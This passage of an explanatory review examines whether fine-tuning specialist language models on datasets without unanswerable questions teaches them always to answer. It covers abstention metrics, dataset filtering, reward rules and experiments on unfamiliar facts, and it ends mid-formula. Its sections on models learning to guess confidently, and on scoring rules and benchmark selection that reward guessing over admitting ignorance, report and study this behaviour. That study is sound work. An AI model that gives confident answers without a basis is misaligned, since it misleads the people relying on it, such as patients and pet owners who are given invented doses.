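# Does fine-tuning data without unanswerable questions teach specialist models always to answer?

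## What abstention is and what a corpus without unanswerable items lacks

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software builds a reply by picking one token after another. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. Many then train it further on one field, such as medicine, banking or mathematics, to produce a specialist model. The extra training data usually consist of questions with correct answers.

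Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, either because the model doesn't know the answer or because the question doesn't have a definite one. An answer-always corpus is a training set that pairs every question with a definite answer, so it contains no examples of abstention. A model trained on such a corpus may learn to answer every question, including those it should leave open.

### How a general model becomes a specialist

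In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on questions paired with target answers, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each target more probable. After thousands of such pairs, the model tends to reply to new questions the way the targets do. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this stage teaches formatting and the basics of following instructions. Always giving a definite answer is arguably a matter of format too, which is one reason to suspect that a corpus in which every question gets an answer could teach it.

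In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rewards them, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The rule can be another model that imitates human preferences between replies. For mathematics and similar subjects, the rule often just checks the final answer against a reference, a variant Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This check needs a reference answer, so questions without one tend to drop out before training starts.

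Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, used both methods to train a medical specialist model. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model from Meta, and prepared about 40,000 problems from medical exams. For half of the problems, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, search for reasoning that reached the known answer, and they fine-tuned Llama to reproduce it. For the other half, Llama produced its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for a reply that skipped the reasoning. There was no separate reward for a justified "I don't know". The model's score on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, rose from 58.7% to 72.6%.

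Some specialist models are trained on more than specialist data. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of that medical model kept the training recipe of the general model Gemma 3 and added medical data. The recipe combines reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns to match the token probabilities of a "teacher" model.

### When a model should not answer

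*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 test sets, counts a response as an abstention if it refrains from directly answering the question, for example by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. In one of its examples, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight instead of naming a dose.

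The dog's weight is a missing detail, and the question becomes easy once the owner supplies it. Information can also be missing from a document, as when someone gives the model a contract and asks about a deadline that the contract never mentions. Other questions rest on a false premise. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" and counts "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention, although a model that gives this reply isn't admitting ignorance. There are also questions that nobody can answer, such as what Socrates ate on his tenth birthday. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes a search for unanswerable questions on sites such as Quora that found 2,858 candidates. Three annotators, working independently, agreed on 1,032 of them.

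Finally, the answer may be on record somewhere but missing from what the model has learned. A missing weight is missing for every model, so one label works for all of them, but whether a model has learned the year some minor bridge opened varies by model, and anyone building a training set has to test for it. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoid this testing by replacing real entities with fictional ones. For example, they change a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* into one about a made-up novel, *Starlight Reverie*. No model can have learned who wrote it, but the question now also has a false premise, so it is an imperfect substitute for a question about a real fact that a model hasn't learned.

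*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much these cases have in common inside a model. It tested probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, as detectors of unanswerable questions in six open models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes trained on one dataset and tested on another scored 0.77 to 0.97 between mathematics datasets with missing information, and 0.77 to 0.90 between two datasets in which a passage lacks the answer. The probes therefore transferred well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, but this doesn't show that a model that learns to abstain when numbers are missing will also object to a question about winged leopards.

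Safety refusal can look like abstention in a model's output, but it is a different behaviour. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that a model refuses when a request is harmful, even if it could comply, and abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. The field uses these terms loosely, and Wen, Yao and colleagues call both behaviours "abstention" in their 2025 survey, *Know Your Limits*. That wider definition is unhelpful for studying the effects of training data in which every question is answered, because a model can always decline to write a lock-picking tutorial and still invent a dose for the dog.

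### Where specialist questions come from

Much of the material comes from exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, took MedQA from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, 10,178 of them for training. Each question has four options, one of them right. Exam boards have to mark candidates, so they write questions that have a right answer and include enough information to find it. Anyone who wants to test abstention on MedQA therefore has to remove information from the questions first. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a language model lists the key facts in each question, picks the one whose absence would most hinder the solution, and rewrites the question without it.

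Developers who reuse exam questions often filter them further. Chen and colleagues began with 192,000 questions from MedQA and a similar set, MedMCQA. They dropped short questions, questions with several correct answers, and questions that three small models all got right. Then they had GPT-4o remove any question whose answer might be ambiguous or not unique. The removed questions probably include many that a careful doctor would have answered with "it depends".

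Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *MedCaseReasoning* from case reports, in which doctors describe a patient with a rare or puzzling illness. They started with 98,994 reports and kept those that discuss a differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms). They then removed cases with seriously deficient presentations, fewer than two plausible alternatives, or no stated final diagnosis. After a last quality check, 14,489 remained. The reasoning in these reports is full of doubt, since the doctors rule out one disease after another, but every case ends in a diagnosis. Many real patients wait a long time for a diagnosis, and a model trained on this set gets no examples of patients who are still waiting.

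Mathematics datasets go furthest in excluding unanswerable items, because their answers have to be marked automatically. For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) selected 251,122 problems for reinforcement learning from a pool of 643,374 drawn from school exams, competitions and synthetic word problems. They required a single correct answer that a program can check, which ruled out proofs. They removed problems containing a hyperlink, since the link might hold information needed for the solution. For most of the large sources, they also generated dozens of attempts per problem with two Llama models and kept the problem only if at least one attempt matched the reference answer. They also deleted two problems whose recorded "solution" was a note that the source contained no solution.

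Such filters make sense because an unsolvable problem with a number attached as its answer is noise. But the same problem would be a usable unanswerable item if its target were "this cannot be solved, because a condition is missing", and the usual pipelines delete it instead of relabeling it.

Textbook-like sources and synthetic data also tend toward answerable questions. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) lists MedQuAD among the common fine-tuning sets. MedQuAD contains more than 40,000 question-answer pairs from US National Institutes of Health websites, which exist to give answers. The prompt in *FineMedLM-o1* (2025) for generating medical questions from web text requires each question to include all the information needed to answer it, which rules out a question that omits a dog's weight when the answer depends on it.

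People looking for information ask a different mix of questions, including some that can't be answered. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that annotators marked 14% of the queries in Natural Questions, a collection of real searches, as bad questions. The 800 unanswerable queries it examined from that set and a multilingual one included ill-defined questions, questions with false premises, and questions whose answer was not in the supplied article. Not all specialist sets lack such items. Wen and colleagues note that PubMedQA, a biomedical set, allows "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no" where the given context leaves high uncertainty. It is an exception among the sets described here.

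### SQuAD before and after 2018

Reading-comprehension researchers encountered this gap well before specialist chatbots existed. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, released more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers had written about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a segment of the accompanying passage. A system could therefore do well by picking the segment that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether the passage answered it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, identified this guarantee of an answer as one root cause of the shallow tricks such systems relied on.

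SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to resemble answerable questions and to have a plausible wrong answer in the passage. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The unanswerable question is what the 1937 treaty was called, which the passage never states. The training set had no unanswerable questions in version 1.1, but in version 2.0 it had 43,498 out of 130,319, or one third.

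The best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 85.8 on version 1.1 and 66.3 on version 2.0, while people scored 91.2 and 89.5. These are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the words in an answer and the reference. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks and any other response earns none. A program that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9 on version 2.0, so the system was closer to that baseline than to human performance. Roughly half of its wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the decoys the crowdworkers had planted.

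The fall of 19.5 points shows that systems of that time found it hard to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, even with examples to learn from. The researchers trained the system on each version's own data, so the one that scored 66.3 had already seen tens of thousands of unanswerable items, and its lower score should not be read as damage from answer-always training. Later systems did much better. Stanford University's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard lists one from June 2021 at 93.2, above the human score of 89.5, which shows that systems could learn to abstain on this kind of unanswerable question, in the style of the training items.

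### Counting abstentions

A test that mixes both sorts of question has five possible outcomes, which Wen and colleagues number. On an answerable question the model is correct (N1), is wrong (N2) or abstains (N3). On an unanswerable one it answers anyway (N4) or abstains (N5). Three measures follow:

- Abstention recall is N5 / (N4 + N5), the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.
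- Abstention precision is N5 / (N3 + N5), the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.
- The over-abstention rate is N3 / (N1 + N2 + N3), the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

Papers use these terms differently. The definition of recall above comes from AbstentionBench. Wen and colleagues add N2 to the denominator, which counts every wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention and so lowers the recall of any model that makes such errors. Itai and colleagues use "abstention rate" for recall, while in the survey that term means the share of all questions on which the model abstains. Over-abstention strictly means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly, but the formula also counts answerable questions where the model did not know the answer and was right to abstain.

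Measuring abstention also requires deciding whether each reply is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues use a small Llama model for this, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Differences of one or two percentage points between models therefore deserve little weight.

Here is how the measures can come apart, with made-up numbers for a test of 100 questions, 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable:

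| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable, correct (N1) | 48 | 60 |
| Answerable, wrong (N2) | 16 | 20 |
| Answerable, abstained (N3) | 16 | 0 |
| Unanswerable, answered anyway (N4) | 8 | 20 |
| Unanswerable, abstained (N5) | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 60% | 75% |
| Abstention recall | 60% | 0% |
| Abstention precision | 43% | undefined |
| Over-abstention rate | 20% | 0% |

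On a benchmark of only the 80 answerable questions, the model gains 15 points and stops over-abstaining. Over the whole test, though, answers that are wrong or have no basis rise from 24 to 40. A combined score can also hide this increase. The share of all 100 questions that the model handles properly, by answering correctly or abstaining when it should, is 60% both before (48 + 12) and after (60 + 0). Abstention recall does show the loss, but computing it requires unanswerable questions, and an exam-based test set has none unless somebody adds them.

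## What the training objective predicts

Concern about fine-tuning data without unanswerable questions combines three separate claims. The creation claim is that such data makes a model tend to answer every question, whatever the model did before. The erasure claim is that the starting model (the model before this fine-tuning) had already learned to abstain, and that further training removes the habit. The unfamiliarity claim is that the data does harm only through unfamiliar questions, meaning those with answers the starting model doesn't know.

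All three could be true at once, but experiments can distinguish them. The table shows, for each one, what should happen to abstention recall after fine-tuning if it alone is true.

| Experiment | Creation | Erasure | Unfamiliarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The starting model has had no training in abstention | Falls from whatever level it had | No change, since there is no habit to lose | Falls if the corpus has unfamiliar items |
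| The corpus has only questions that the starting model can answer | Falls | Falls if the starting model used to abstain | No change |
| The corpus has no questions in it, only (say) texts to translate | No change | May fall | No change |

Interference is a separate effect, in which training on new facts may damage the model's recall of facts it had already learned. The model would then give more wrong answers even though it is no more likely to attempt an answer than before.

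### Imitating someone who knows more

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, set out the imitation argument in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what a human expert did, as supervised fine-tuning does. Problems arise when the expert knew something the model doesn't.

Suppose the training examples come from a vet's records. The vet weighed every dog before prescribing 5 mg per kilogram, but the written questions leave the weight out. Half the dogs weigh 10 kg and half weigh 20 kg. The model imitates the vet best by answering 50 mg half the time and 100 mg the other half. It never asks for the weight because the vet, having already weighed each dog, never asked for it.

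In general, if x is the response and h is whatever the expert knew and the model doesn't, the model learns

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over the possible values of h.

Sampling from this distribution is the same as drawing a value of h at random, using the probability the model assigns to each value, and then acting as if the model had observed it. The hidden h can be a measurement, a remembered fact or even a matter of skill. Gao's example of a skill is a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the expert and so uses a calculator too rarely. Gao also points out that the output doesn't reveal the failure, since a guessed dose looks just like a calculated one.

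John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to facts in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder reported. If a fine-tuning set asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, a model that learned the answer in pretraining is trained to state what it has learned. If the set also asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never encountered *Solo*, it is trained to answer without the information. The same training pair can therefore have opposite effects on two models. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model is trained on a larger one's output, because the larger model has learned more. Specialist training sets, including Chen and colleagues' medical set, are often made this way.

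The opposite mismatch is also possible. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, notes that a model that copies a teacher's "I don't know" may learn to withhold answers that it has but the teacher lacked. Schulman advised including examples that express uncertainty or challenge a premise, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do so.

Goldberg's essay restates Schulman's argument at greater length and spells out what can happen when a model trains on an answer it doesn't know. The model may simply memorize the question and answer, which is harmless, or it may generalize and learn to make things up. Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", which seems too strong, because it doesn't establish which of the two will happen. One reader commented that if fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, the model may just learn the missing fact. Another cited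 OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where supervised fine-tuned models hallucinated less than the models they started from, and also less than models with further reinforcement learning. A third replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. These comparisons don't test the mechanism, because they don't separate familiar from unfamiliar training items, but they are evidence against a blanket claim that supervised training makes models hallucinate.

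The imitation argument supports the unfamiliarity claim but provides little support for the other two. When the model knows the answers to the training questions, imitation only teaches it to say what it knows, so it could still abstain on other questions.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned a similar idea into a formula. On a familiar item, a model can lower its loss (the penalty that training minimizes) by giving the right answer. On an unfamiliar item it has no way to pick out the right answer, but it can still learn what sort of response such items have as their target. Kang and colleagues call the best response distribution that ignores the question an intelligent "blind guess":

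P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, s_i), summed over the unfamiliar training items.

Here L is the loss and s_i is the target answer for item i or, in reinforcement learning, the reward function. The hypothesis is that the model learns to produce P_unf on unfamiliar items during fine-tuning, and produces P_unf again when it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an item is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the target. If n_y of the N unfamiliar items have the target y, their total loss is −Σ n_y log P(y), which is smallest when P(y) = n_y / N. So the blind guess that minimizes the loss matches the mix of targets among the unfamiliar items and gives probability zero to any response that never occurs there.

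Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 unfamiliar exam questions with four options each, and the correct answer is A for 400, B for 300, C for 200 and D for 100. The lowest-loss blind guess is A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%, which is right on 30% of the questions (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If the model abstains 10% of the time, those probabilities shrink to 36%, 27%, 18% and 9%. The loss then rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, on each question, and by about 105 in total. Nothing offsets this increase, because no training target is an abstention.

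If the developer relabels 200 of the 1,000 questions as "I don't know", taking a fifth from each letter, the blind guess becomes 32%, 24%, 16% and 8% for the four letters and 20% for abstention. If the developer relabels all 1,000, the blind guess is always abstention. But if the developer puts the 200 abstentions on questions the model can answer, the blind guess doesn't change, because only unfamiliar items enter the sum. According to this formula, the blind guess depends on which items carry the abstentions as well as how many there are.

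A real model can distinguish between kinds of unfamiliar questions. It can tell that a question asks for a year, for example, and guess a year. But this doesn't restore abstention, because however finely the model sorts the unfamiliar items, no group has an abstention among its targets, and the best guess for each group is based on those targets. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned models did move toward P_unf as the test questions became less familiar.

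### Rewards and tests that favour guessing

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar items. One of Kang and colleagues' reward rules gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If c is the probability that the model's answer is right, the average reward for answering is 2c − 3(1 − c) = 5c − 3, which is above 0 only when c is above 60%. A random pick among four options averages −1.75, so a model that can only guess at random should abstain.

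The other rule also deducted 3 points for abstaining. The expected score for answering is 5c − 3, where c is the probability of being right, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, and a guess with no chance scores the same.

Rewards for specialist models can unintentionally have the same defect. Under Chen and colleagues' scoring, a reasoned "I don't know" that the checker treats as wrong earns 0.1, while answering earns 0.1 + 0.9c on average.

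Gao expects reinforcement learning to favour well-calibrated models because overconfident agents get less reward, and Goldberg expects bad scores to teach a model to rely on what it knows or abstain. This works under the rule that gives +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, but not if an abstention scores no better than a wrong answer, because a guess then can't score worse than abstaining. Goldberg also notes that a model that never produces "I don't know" during training can't be rewarded for it, whatever the rule.

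In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test with binary grading, where each response gets 1 or 0 and abstentions always get 0. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

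Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence exceeds t. At t = 60%, the penalty is 1.5 points, so the scores are those of Kang and colleagues' first rule divided by two.

Benchmarks usually aren't training data, so they have to influence models indirectly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes this influence as selection, in which developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly based on benchmark scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher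 than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

A developer who fine-tunes several versions of a medical model and keeps the one with the best MedQA score will tend to keep a version that guesses, even if all the versions saw the same data. So when a released specialist model abstains less than its starting model, the cause may be partly this selection rather than the fine-tuning data alone. The 2026 paper also argues that adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not remove most hallucinations, but that does not show how much they would help in fine-tuning.

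### Paying for justified abstentions

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) added unanswerable mathematics problems to a training set and rewarded abstention on them. A correct answer to an answerable problem scores 1, as does "I don't know" on an unanswerable one. Every other response scores 0.

Let q be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a problem is unanswerable, and let p be its chance of being right if the problem is answerable. Answering earns (1 − q)p on average and abstaining earns q. Abstaining is better when q > (1 − q)p, which rearranges to

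q > p / (1 + p).

A model that gets 90% of similar answerable problems right should abstain when the probability that a problem is unanswerable exceeds 47%. For a model that gets 25% right, the threshold is 20%. Even a perfect solver should abstain when that probability exceeds 50%.

If the training set has no unanswerable problems, q is always 0. Abstaining then earns nothing and answering earns p, so the objective favors answering whenever p is above 0. On problems that the model has no chance of solving, p is also 0, and the objective favors neither choice. But builders of mathematics sets often remove very hard problems, as Albalak and colleagues did, which leaves mainly problems where a guess has some chance of being correct.

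The rule rewards a model for spotting defective problems but not for admitting ignorance. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0 even if the model has only a 1% chance of answering correctly.

### When the training share differs from real use

A model's estimate of q depends partly on how common unanswerable questions were in training. If half were unanswerable, the model will overestimate the chance that a question is unanswerable in a setting where only one in ten is. Statisticians call this change in proportions prior shift, or label shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when a diagnostic classifier trained in normal times should give different results for the same symptoms.

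Bayes' theorem supplies the correction. Write π for the share of unanswerable items in training and π′ for the share in use, and express the model's estimate for a given question as odds, q / (1 − q). Then

odds in use = odds from training × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose π is 50%, π′ is 10%, and the model's q for some question is 70%. The training odds are 2.33, and dividing them by 9 gives a corrected q of about 21%. If p is 50%, the threshold from Shi and colleagues' reward is 33%, so without the correction the model abstains on a question that it should try to answer.

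The model can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose only 1% of its training items were unanswerable, but it is deployed where 14% of questions are, as in Natural Questions. The model's odds that a question is unanswerable should then be multiplied by about 16, which raises an estimate of 5% to 46%. If p is again 50%, the uncorrected model answers when it should abstain.

With an answer-always corpus, π is 0. A model that has fully learned this share gives every question odds of zero, so correcting for the real share would require dividing by zero. Because the model's estimates are the same for every question, no later adjustment of them can tell the questions apart.

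The formula also depends on conditions that language models may not meet. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) states the main one, which is that each class's share may change but its features must stay the same. The unanswerable questions a model receives in use must therefore resemble those in its training data. But a model trained on mathematics problems with a number deleted may well be asked a different kind of unanswerable question, such as one about winged leopards.

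The estimate of q also has to be accurate before it is corrected. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first, and the correction doesn't fix overconfidence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds stays the same size after the correction, so if a detector's odds are three times too high before it, they are still three times too high afterwards.

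A chatbot writes sentences and doesn't normally report q. A developer could instead apply the formula to a separate detector, such as a probe, or choose the share of unanswerable questions in the training data to match the share expected in use.

### From missing examples to always answering

There is a serious objection to the creation claim: a corpus that leaves out unanswerable items doesn't instruct the model to answer them. The loss is a sum over the training items. Imagine two models that answer every exam question in the corpus equally well. Given a question with the crucial fact removed, one invents an answer and the other asks for the fact. Their training losses are identical, because no item in the corpus brings out the difference. The objective alone therefore gives no reason to expect the first model rather than the second. (The same goes for the reward calculation, which shows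 only that abstaining doesn't pay on the solvable problems in the training set.)

The argument also assumes that weight updates that make definite answers more likely on the training questions make them more likely on kinds of question that the corpus lacks. This is plausible because the same weights process every question, and because "give an answer" is a simpler rule than "check whether there is an answer, then give it" and fits an answer-always corpus just as well. But the starting model may already follow the more complicated rule, in which case minimizing the loss does not require it to drop the check. The probes of Kamiński and colleagues suggest that open models often carry the information needed for such a check.

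The erasure claim depends on a similar spillover, whose size probably varies with the starting model. For a model choosing among a fixed set of responses, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score for "abstain" equals the probability that the model gives to abstaining on that item. Training therefore does little to discourage abstention in a model that almost never abstains on the training questions. It discourages abstention much more in a cautious chat model that abstains on a fifth of them, and this effect may carry over to questions on which the model was right to abstain. If so, fine-tuning could reduce warranted abstention most in the models that start out most cautious.

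The objection is much weaker for unfamiliar items, because an answer-always corpus does contain them, each with a definite answer as its target. They give the model examples of answering without knowing. The only remaining assumption is that the model will treat new unfamiliar questions like the old ones instead of memorizing each question-answer pair. Kang and colleagues tested this with questions from the same distribution as their training data. Extending the blind guess to the dog with no recorded weight requires a further assumption that a model responds to a question with missing information as it does to a question whose answer it never learned.

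## Experiments that add unfamiliar facts to the training data

The unfamiliarity claim is the easiest of the three to test, because an experimenter can vary how many of the training answers a model already knows without changing anything else. Most later work builds on the experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which tested Schulman, Gao and Goldberg's conjecture that training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to make things up.

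### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", made from entries in the Wikidata database. The starting model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without instruction training.

To find out which answers the model knew, Gekhman and colleagues put each question to it after ten different sets of four solved examples. After each set they recorded one greedy answer (built from the most probable token at every step) and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. Those 170 answers place a question in one of four categories:

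| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers are correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
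| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

"Unknown" is an estimate, since the model might have given the right answer if it had been allowed more than 170 attempts. The estimate seems to be good, because no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right after fine-tuning on other questions.

The researchers considered using invented facts, which would certainly be new to the model, but decided against it. If they invented a birthplace for a real person, the model might already know the true one, so training would overwrite an old fact instead of adding a new one. Inventing the person as well would avoid this problem but would be less realistic, because most new facts a model encounters are about people and places it has already read about.

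### Early stopping and fifty epochs

Every training set had 6,142 questions, drawn in the same proportions from 12 relations (kinds of fact, such as a place of birth or a record label). Only the share of unknown items differed between sets. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the set, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. Gekhman and colleagues also noted the epoch with the best accuracy on separate development questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth, which is where early stopping would end training.

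Accuracy on new test questions fell as the share of unknown items rose, regardless of how long training lasted. To check whether this was only because sets with more unknown items had fewer useful ones, the researchers deleted the unknown items from each set and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference, so the unknown items had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 epochs, the unknown items clearly reduced accuracy, and larger shares of them reduced it more. It makes sense that the harm appeared only with longer training, because the model learned unknown answers much more slowly than known ones. At the early-stopping point, it had fitted most of the known items but only a few of the unknown ones.

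A regression over all these runs puts numbers on the effect. Counting an item as fitted once the model gives its training answer, test accuracy in percent was roughly

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known items fitted / all items) − 8.3 × (unknown items fitted / all items),

with an R² of 0.86, meaning that the formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. Fitting the unknown half should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, and on that mix accuracy did fall from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. (This checks the fit, not the theory, since the regression used the same runs.) Models fit unknown items late, so the −8.3 could partly reflect long training. But the sets without unknown items lost very little between early stopping and epoch 50, so long training is unlikely to be the main cause.

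Accuracy fell most when the model was trained only on unknown facts, from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On highly known test questions, which the model had answered correctly every time before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. When the model was trained on highly known facts instead, it still answered 98.4% of these questions correctly after 50 epochs. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6% at early stopping and 43.2% after 50 epochs, so a developer who keeps only highly known facts loses some accuracy.

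Models also became worse at recalling kinds of fact that were not in the training data. For example, a model that learned where unfamiliar places are became worse at saying who had founded a company. On seven unrelated relations, the regression coefficients were +3.2 for known items and −3.0 for unknown ones, with an R² of 0.95. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the conjecture, because it suggested that the model had probably learned the behaviour of giving answers with no basis in what it knows.

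The measurements don't fully support that reading. The paper defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. It acknowledges that this definition doesn't distinguish a model that has lost the fact from one that still has it but gives a different answer. A loss of abstention also can't explain the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%, because the model answered every test question both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. It abstained only in a separate run that relabelled the unknown items "I don't know".

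### Guessing, crowding or interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) dispute the behavioural explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They rebuilt the experiment with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, training it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and testing it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown answers. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy ended at 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters behaved similarly, ending at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

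So training on thousands of questions with definite answers did not harm the model's recall of well-known facts, as long as it already knew the answers. But training on highly known facts alone cut accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 4 or 5%, which was lower than after training on the mixture. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model had adapted to facts that are easy to retrieve, at the expense of harder ones.

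They then compared three explanations for the forgetting. In the behavioural explanation, fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. Any kind of unknown fact should then do similar damage. In the capacity explanation, the model has limited room and new facts replace old ones, so the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. In the interference explanation, learning a fact disturbs other facts whose internal representations resemble it, so the damage should depend on that resemblance.

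To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. They made some names by combining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. With name-like places, held-out accuracy fell by 10.3 points at 10,000 new facts and by 39 points at a million. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points regardless of the number of new facts. Using made-up or random country labels instead hardly changed the losses, which at a million facts were 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 points for identifiers.

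The model was trained on a million random identifiers, each paired with a country it could not have learned beforehand. This is a very large amount of training to answer without knowledge, yet the model retained almost all the old facts. That result is hard to reconcile with a simple capacity limit, or with a general habit of guessing that makes all answers worse.

The contrast between names and identifiers might still depend on something other than resemblance, so Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by swapping one or two pieces of a name-like place for pieces of random identifier. They measured resemblance in the starting model, before any fine-tuning, as the average cosine similarity between its internal vectors for the invented places and for real cities (1 means that two vectors point the same way). Each condition had 10,000 new facts:

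| Invented place | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name built from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses rank in the same order as the similarities. This is probably the best piece of evidence for interference, although the whole series uses one small model and one relation, the country a place is in.

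### How learning Bergadena can spoil Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory. Each subject x has a vector k_x, called its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The model scores every possible answer for a subject and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose it takes one small training step on a new subject x_j with answer a_j. For an old subject x_h, the score of answer y then changes by

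η ⟨u_y, u_{a_j} − ū_j⟩ × ⟨k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}⟩.

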